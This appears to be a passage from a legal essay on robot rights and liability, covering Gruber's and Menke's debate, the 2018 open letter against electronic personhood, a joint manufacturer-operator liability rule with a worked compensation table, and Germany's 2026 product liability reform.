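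Vulnerability does not settle the question either, because it can be understood in two ways. If a being is vulnerable only when things can go badly from its own point of view, a machine that could suffer would qualify, but a pond would not. If any living thing that can be damaged is vulnerable, the pond's inhabitants qualify and machines are excluded, but Gruber would have to explain why damage to a plant matters more than damage to a robot when neither feels anything. His reference to the foreseeable future suggests that he does not regard the exclusion of machines as permanent.

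An artefact can also gain protection as part of a human being. Maatz (2025), in *Deanthropocentric Legal Subjectivity*, argues that lawyers can protect people effectively only if they also protect those people's technical extensions and digital images. One of his examples is the virtual human twin, a digital model of a person for use in health care. A law that protected the twin for this reason would be protecting the patient, so it would not give the twin rights of its own.

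### Menke's reply

The philosopher Christoph Menke, whose theory of rights Gruber had drawn on, replied in the same journal issue. In *Warum Rechte?* ("Why rights?"), Menke (2016) starts from the history of emancipation. Since the bourgeois revolutions, people have fought domination by inventing new rights. The prevailing idea of a right-holder as someone independent and his own master excluded workers, women, Black people and gay people, so they had to change that idea, not simply demand the rights that others already had. Advocates of rights for animals and artefacts see their demand as the next step.

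Menke thinks this step differs from the earlier ones. To have rights is to have a status that obliges others to consider you for your own sake, and an animal or an artefact could in principle receive such a status. But the people in the earlier struggles also demanded their rights. Menke argues that anyone who fights for a right of their own also claims rights for everyone, whether they know it or not, so a legal person was also a political agent. Animals and artefacts cannot make such demands. Others would have to confer rights on them, and they would be legal persons without being political agents. Menke credits Gruber with openly accepting this consequence by basing rights on one-sided care.

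Conferring rights, however, requires someone with the power to do so. Menke takes from Hegel the idea that a legal order made up only of conferred rights presupposes a sovereign state, a "lord of the world", that creates and maintains it. On this view, granting rights to beings that cannot claim them is a way of ruling over them.

He does not want to return to the older kind of rights, because he thinks they contain a contradiction. People win them through emancipatory politics, but the rights then limit that politics by protecting each individual's private will, whatever it happens to be, from further political challenge.

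Finally, Menke agrees with Gruber that the purpose of law should be to secure equal participation in social life. He accepts that animals, machines and even materials can be parts of a social practice and have a status within it beyond their usefulness. He doubts that this status can amount to equality with beings who can reflect on their part in society and govern themselves. He also asks whether rights are a suitable tool for human beings. In his view, a right can only secure the possibility of not taking part. That is legitimate, but it presupposes a law that organises equal power to participate directly, which he calls "law without rights".

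Gruber's essay offers a partial answer on the conferral of rights. The refugees he describes can demand rights, but this does not help them when no state listens. The ability to demand rights is also not necessary for having them, since infants have rights they have never claimed. Menke could answer that infants, unlike ponds, normally grow into political agents. Gruber also bases rights on the holder's vulnerability, which gives judges a reason to uphold them that does not depend on a ruler's goodwill. But someone still has to decide which beings are vulnerable and who may speak for them, and the beings themselves cannot challenge a bad decision.

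Menke's criticism weakens the case for a humanoid robot's rights less than the case for the pond's. A robot that met Gruber's conditions would strive for recognition and understand other people to some extent, so it might demand rights for itself. It would then matter whether the demand was the robot's own or built in by the manufacturer. Gruber's requirement of an independent life history may be more useful for answering that question than as a general theory of thinking.

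Gruber does not explain why care for vulnerable beings should take the form of rights. Hiebaum (2025), in *Legal Personhood for Nonhuman and Future Entities*, describes legal rights, and the personhood they imply, as one way to protect non-human entities. German legislators have protected animals mainly by imposing duties on people. The Animal Welfare Act forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without reasonable cause, but it does not make the animal a legal person. Legislators could protect a machine in the same way if it could suffer.

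Giving machines rights would have an advantage if a representative could sue in the machine's name when officials failed to act. But legislators can also authorise associations to sue, as they have done in environmental law. Gruber considers supplementing individual rights with legal protection for social systems and institutions, which comes closer to Menke's position. However, he proposes this for the sake of human beings whom existing law fails to protect, and he returns to rights when he discusses animals and habitats.

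## Whether a liable machine would protect its manufacturer

If a robot itself owed compensation for the damage it caused, the company that built it might no longer have to pay. Gizmodo cited this worry as one reason 156 experts signed an open letter to the European Commission in 2018, but the letter does not mention it. In 2013, Gruber had already proposed a liability rule under which the manufacturer would still have to pay.

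### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the letter. In her call for signatures, Nevejans (2018) warned that the Commission's first communication on artificial intelligence and robotics, then in preparation, could include legal personality for robots. A signatory in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) says that Nevejans drafted the letter in March 2018, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates it to 5 April. The letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries in mid-April, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, and 257 by 8 June.

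UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints the full text. The signatories supported European rules for robots and asked the EU to prepare them without haste or bias, putting the protection of users and third parties first. But they opposed paragraph 59(f) of Parliament's resolution, which contained the option of an electronic person. Euronews (2018) quoted them as calling such a status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

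The signatories thought Parliament had started from the mistaken belief that nobody could prove who was liable for damage done by an autonomous robot. In their view, this belief overrated even the most advanced robots, rested on a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning, and owed something to science fiction and sensational press announcements. Their legal argument has held up better than their technical one, since AI agents now carry out long tasks in ways nobody specified in advance. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed, told Gizmodo that cats make autonomous decisions too and nobody holds the cat responsible. German law holds the cat's keeper liable, without proof of fault, under section 833 of the Civil Code. Legislators can make someone liable for unpredictable behaviour without finding out what caused it.

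The signatories then rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status. A robot modelled on the natural person, they argued, would acquire human rights, including dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a good argument against treating robots like human beings, but Parliament had mentioned only a duty to compensate.

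They also argued that legislators could not use the model of a company or other legal entity, because human beings represent and direct such an entity and none do so for a robot. That is true of robots today, but a statute could require someone to manage a robot's money and answer claims against it, much as a board of human beings manages a German foundation, which has assets but no members.

The remaining model was the trust, in which one person manages assets for another's benefit. The signatories found it too complex and too dependent on specialists. They added that it would still need a human trustee as a last resort and would not settle who was liable. They did not discuss a limited status designed for the purpose, which is what Gruber means by partial legal capacity.

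### The shield objection

Gizmodo's article contains the objection that the letter lacks. A company can be sued in its own name while its owners and employees are protected from liability, and the article asks whether manufacturers and owners of robot persons would be absolved in the same way. Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. The robot becomes the debtor for the damage it causes.
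2. It can pay only from its own assets, and these are limited.
3. The manufacturer and the operator, who might otherwise have owed compensation, are released.
4. Victims bear whatever the robot cannot pay, or the public does through health and social insurance.

Making a robot liable does not necessarily release its manufacturer and operator, because the law often adds a debtor and keeps the old one. For example, a German employee who carelessly injures a passer-by at work can be liable to that person alongside the employer. Parliament did not say in paragraph 59(f) whether anyone else would remain liable once a robot became liable.

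Protection from liability does not require an electronic person either. Another of Parliament's options would have limited the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund, without changing the robot's status. An operator can also run robots through a German limited company, which needs share capital of only 25,000 euros. The objection therefore applies to undercapitalised debtors in general, of which a liable robot would be a new kind.

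Darling objected instead that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Even if every victim received full compensation, a manufacturer who never paid any of it would have less reason to build safe robots.

### Gruber's joint rule

Gruber arrived at his rule by rejecting the alternatives. Product liability would rarely help the visitor whom the household robot knocked down the stairs, because even highly specialised experts could not say clearly where a defect lay. Gruber expected that the visitor would be unable to prove even an unambiguous defect with so many manufacturers, programmers, operators, users and connected machines involved. If the visitor did prove one, the manufacturer could still use the development-risk defence, that the defect was undetectable at the time of sale.

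Like the later signatories, Gruber thought robots were autonomous in at most a very basic sense. His doubts about proof came from the number of people and devices involved, so they don't depend on overestimating what robots can do.

Gruber objected to ever wider duties of care for users. He built on the legal scholar Gert Brüggemeier, who had called the German law of negligence a secret substitute for strict liability. Gruber saw the same development in the eBay cases and called it "crypto" strict liability. He also thought it unfair to burden the user first when the manufacturer might have built the potential for error into the product.

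One possible remedy was a general clause, as in French law, making people strictly liable for things in their charge. Gruber saw advantages in this because courts could apply the clause to each new technology without waiting for a statute. He decided against copying the French rule because it would leave unresolved conflicts to an unknown number of future judgments, and he wanted people to know in advance what they might owe.

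Gruber used Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to decide who should pay. The same possible loss is a risk for those who decide to accept it and a danger for those who have no part in the decision. The manufacturer decides to sell the robot and the operator decides to use it, but the visitor on the stairs had no part in either decision. Gruber regarded guaranteed compensation as a condition for being allowed to introduce a risky technology.

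This offers an answer to Auer's later demand for a reason to shift accidental losses. By itself, though, it would also make careful cyclists liable, because they endanger pedestrians who had no say, and cyclists normally pay only for carelessness. Gruber therefore also needs his claim that nobody can fully control the robot, however careful they are.

Gruber thought that operator liability on the railway model presupposed control of the machine, and that this control would decline as robots became more complex. He therefore proposed making the manufacturer and operator jointly and severally liable if a robot's operation kills someone, injures their body or health, or damages property. The victim could claim the whole sum from either without proving fault or a defect. The wording resembles section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, which makes the keeper of a car liable, but Gruber adds the manufacturer.

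The two debtors then divide the liability between themselves. Under section 426 of the Civil Code, co-debtors share equally unless a different division is specified. Gruber wanted statutes to specify the division, with separate rules for household, traffic, care and surgical robots. A manufacturer who proved that the robot had no defect and met the state of science and technology could recover more from the operator, but would always bear a minimum share as its part of the development risk. Gruber gave no percentages. Negligence liability would continue alongside the new rule.

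The draft does not cover purely financial loss, so it would help the visitor on the stairs but not the wholesaler whose customer's software agent ordered too much coffee. For such losses, Gruber's proposals still depend on the agent's own assets or on insurance.

### An accident costing 100,000 euros

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on who else is liable. Suppose a household robot injures a visitor, causing 100,000 euros of damage. Under the joint rule, the statute for household robots divides the cost equally, but a manufacturer that proves there was no defect pays only 20 per cent. Under the electronic person rule, the operator has given the robot 30,000 euros and nobody else is liable. In the insured version, the operator also buys insurance for whatever the robot cannot pay.

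| Arrangement | Visitor receives | Manufacturer bears | Operator bears | Insurer bears | Visitor's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule, absence of a defect not proved | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint rule, manufacturer proves there was no defect | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Electronic person alone | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 (the robot's funds) | 0 | 70,000 |
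| Electronic person with compulsory insurance | 100,000 | 0 | 30,000 (the robot's funds), plus premiums | 70,000 | 0 |

The joint rule exposes the manufacturer to liability even when its product has no defect. In this accident, it pays 20,000 euros. If the operator is bankrupt, the visitor can still claim 100,000 euros from the manufacturer, which then cannot recover the operator's share. The visitor is left without full compensation only if both are insolvent. Insurance would cover that case too. Gruber expected fixed shares to make the risk easier to insure, but his draft sentence does not require insurance.

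Electronic personhood alone creates the situation that the shield objection describes. Compulsory insurance compensates the visitor in full if the cover is high enough. With a limit of 50,000 euros, the visitor would receive 80,000 and lose the rest. Insurance does less to address Darling's complaint, because the manufacturer still pays nothing after the accident. The manufacturer would feel the cost only if insurers charged more for accident-prone models and buyers therefore chose others.

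### The robot as sole debtor

The shield objection fails against the joint rule because that rule never releases the manufacturer. Near the end of the article, however, Gruber suggested that the robot with assets but no basic rights could itself be liable, an idea he admitted might still seem somewhat bold. He did not say whether the manufacturer would then remain liable as well.

Gruber's article can be read either way. He presented the liable robot as a further way of collectivising and spreading risk, which suggests one more debtor beside the others. He also expected fault-based liability to keep its central function, so a careless manufacturer would presumably still have to pay. But when he listed the possible solutions at the start of the article, he presented the electronic person as an alternative to making the manufacturer, operator or user liable. In the closing pages, he also contrasted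 people who know that they are liable with people who know that the robot "itself" is liable.

If the robot replaces the others as the strictly liable party, the objection applies to every accident for which nobody can prove fault or a defect. Such accidents led Gruber to look for a new rule. He thought people who knew the extent of liability from the start would be best placed to decide on safeguards, reserves and insurance. That is plausible if they will have to pay the damages themselves, but an operator who knows only the robot will have to pay has a reason to give it as little money as possible.

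Gruber's earlier requirement for software agents comes closer to a solution. It had the user fund the agent in advance or take out insurance. Applied to the robot, it would weaken the objection only up to the required sum. Gruber named no minimum, and if the user provided 30,000 euros in advance, the visitor would still be 70,000 short. It would be simpler to keep the joint rule and add the robot as a third debtor. The visitor would then lose nothing by the robot's new status, but it would be hard to say what purpose the status served.

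Gruber has since published a 2023 article on liability models for medical AI and, with Maatz, an entry on electronic personhood titled "ePerson". Either may settle whether the manufacturer stays liable, so the gap described here is in the 2013 proposal and may not remain in his present view.

### Product liability from December 2026

Legislators have meanwhile dealt with part of Gruber's complaint about proof by reforming product liability, without giving machines legal status. Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the Bundestag scheduled its vote on the German act implementing Directive 2024/2853 for 8 October 2026. In a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the governing coalition announced that the act had passed. According to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the act also lets consumers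 claim for lost data from 9 December.

The injured visitor would still have to show that the robot was defective, but this would be easier. Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that a claimant who makes a plausible case can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and that presumptions apply in the claimant's favour if the defendant refuses. German civil procedure had generally not required disclosure on this scale, and the German chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK) criticised the duty on grounds of procedural fairness in its *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

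The directive also lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise later through software they still control. These provisions answer several of the questions that Gruber thought in 2013 would defeat a claimant.

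Gruber's joint rule would have made the manufacturer pay its minimum share even if the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Under product liability law, a manufacturer that shows its robot was that safe owes nothing. The directive also keeps the development-risk defence, though member states may withdraw it under certain conditions.

The new law is harsher on one point than the railway statutes, which capped what operators owed. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed, notes that the reform abolishes the maximum sums for product liability.

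The larger difference is that the directive does not make operators liable merely for using a robot. The AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025 would also have made negligence claims against operators easier, by providing for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and by presuming a link between a proven fault and what the system did. It would not have introduced strict liability. Without strict liability, a visitor injured by a robot that had no defect must prove the owner's negligence under national law, and Gruber's prediction of ever wider duties of supervision still applies.

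For cars, German law already comes closer to his model. The keeper is liable without fault even when the car drives itself, insurance is compulsory, and the insurer can try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer if the car was defective. No such arrangement exists for household robots.
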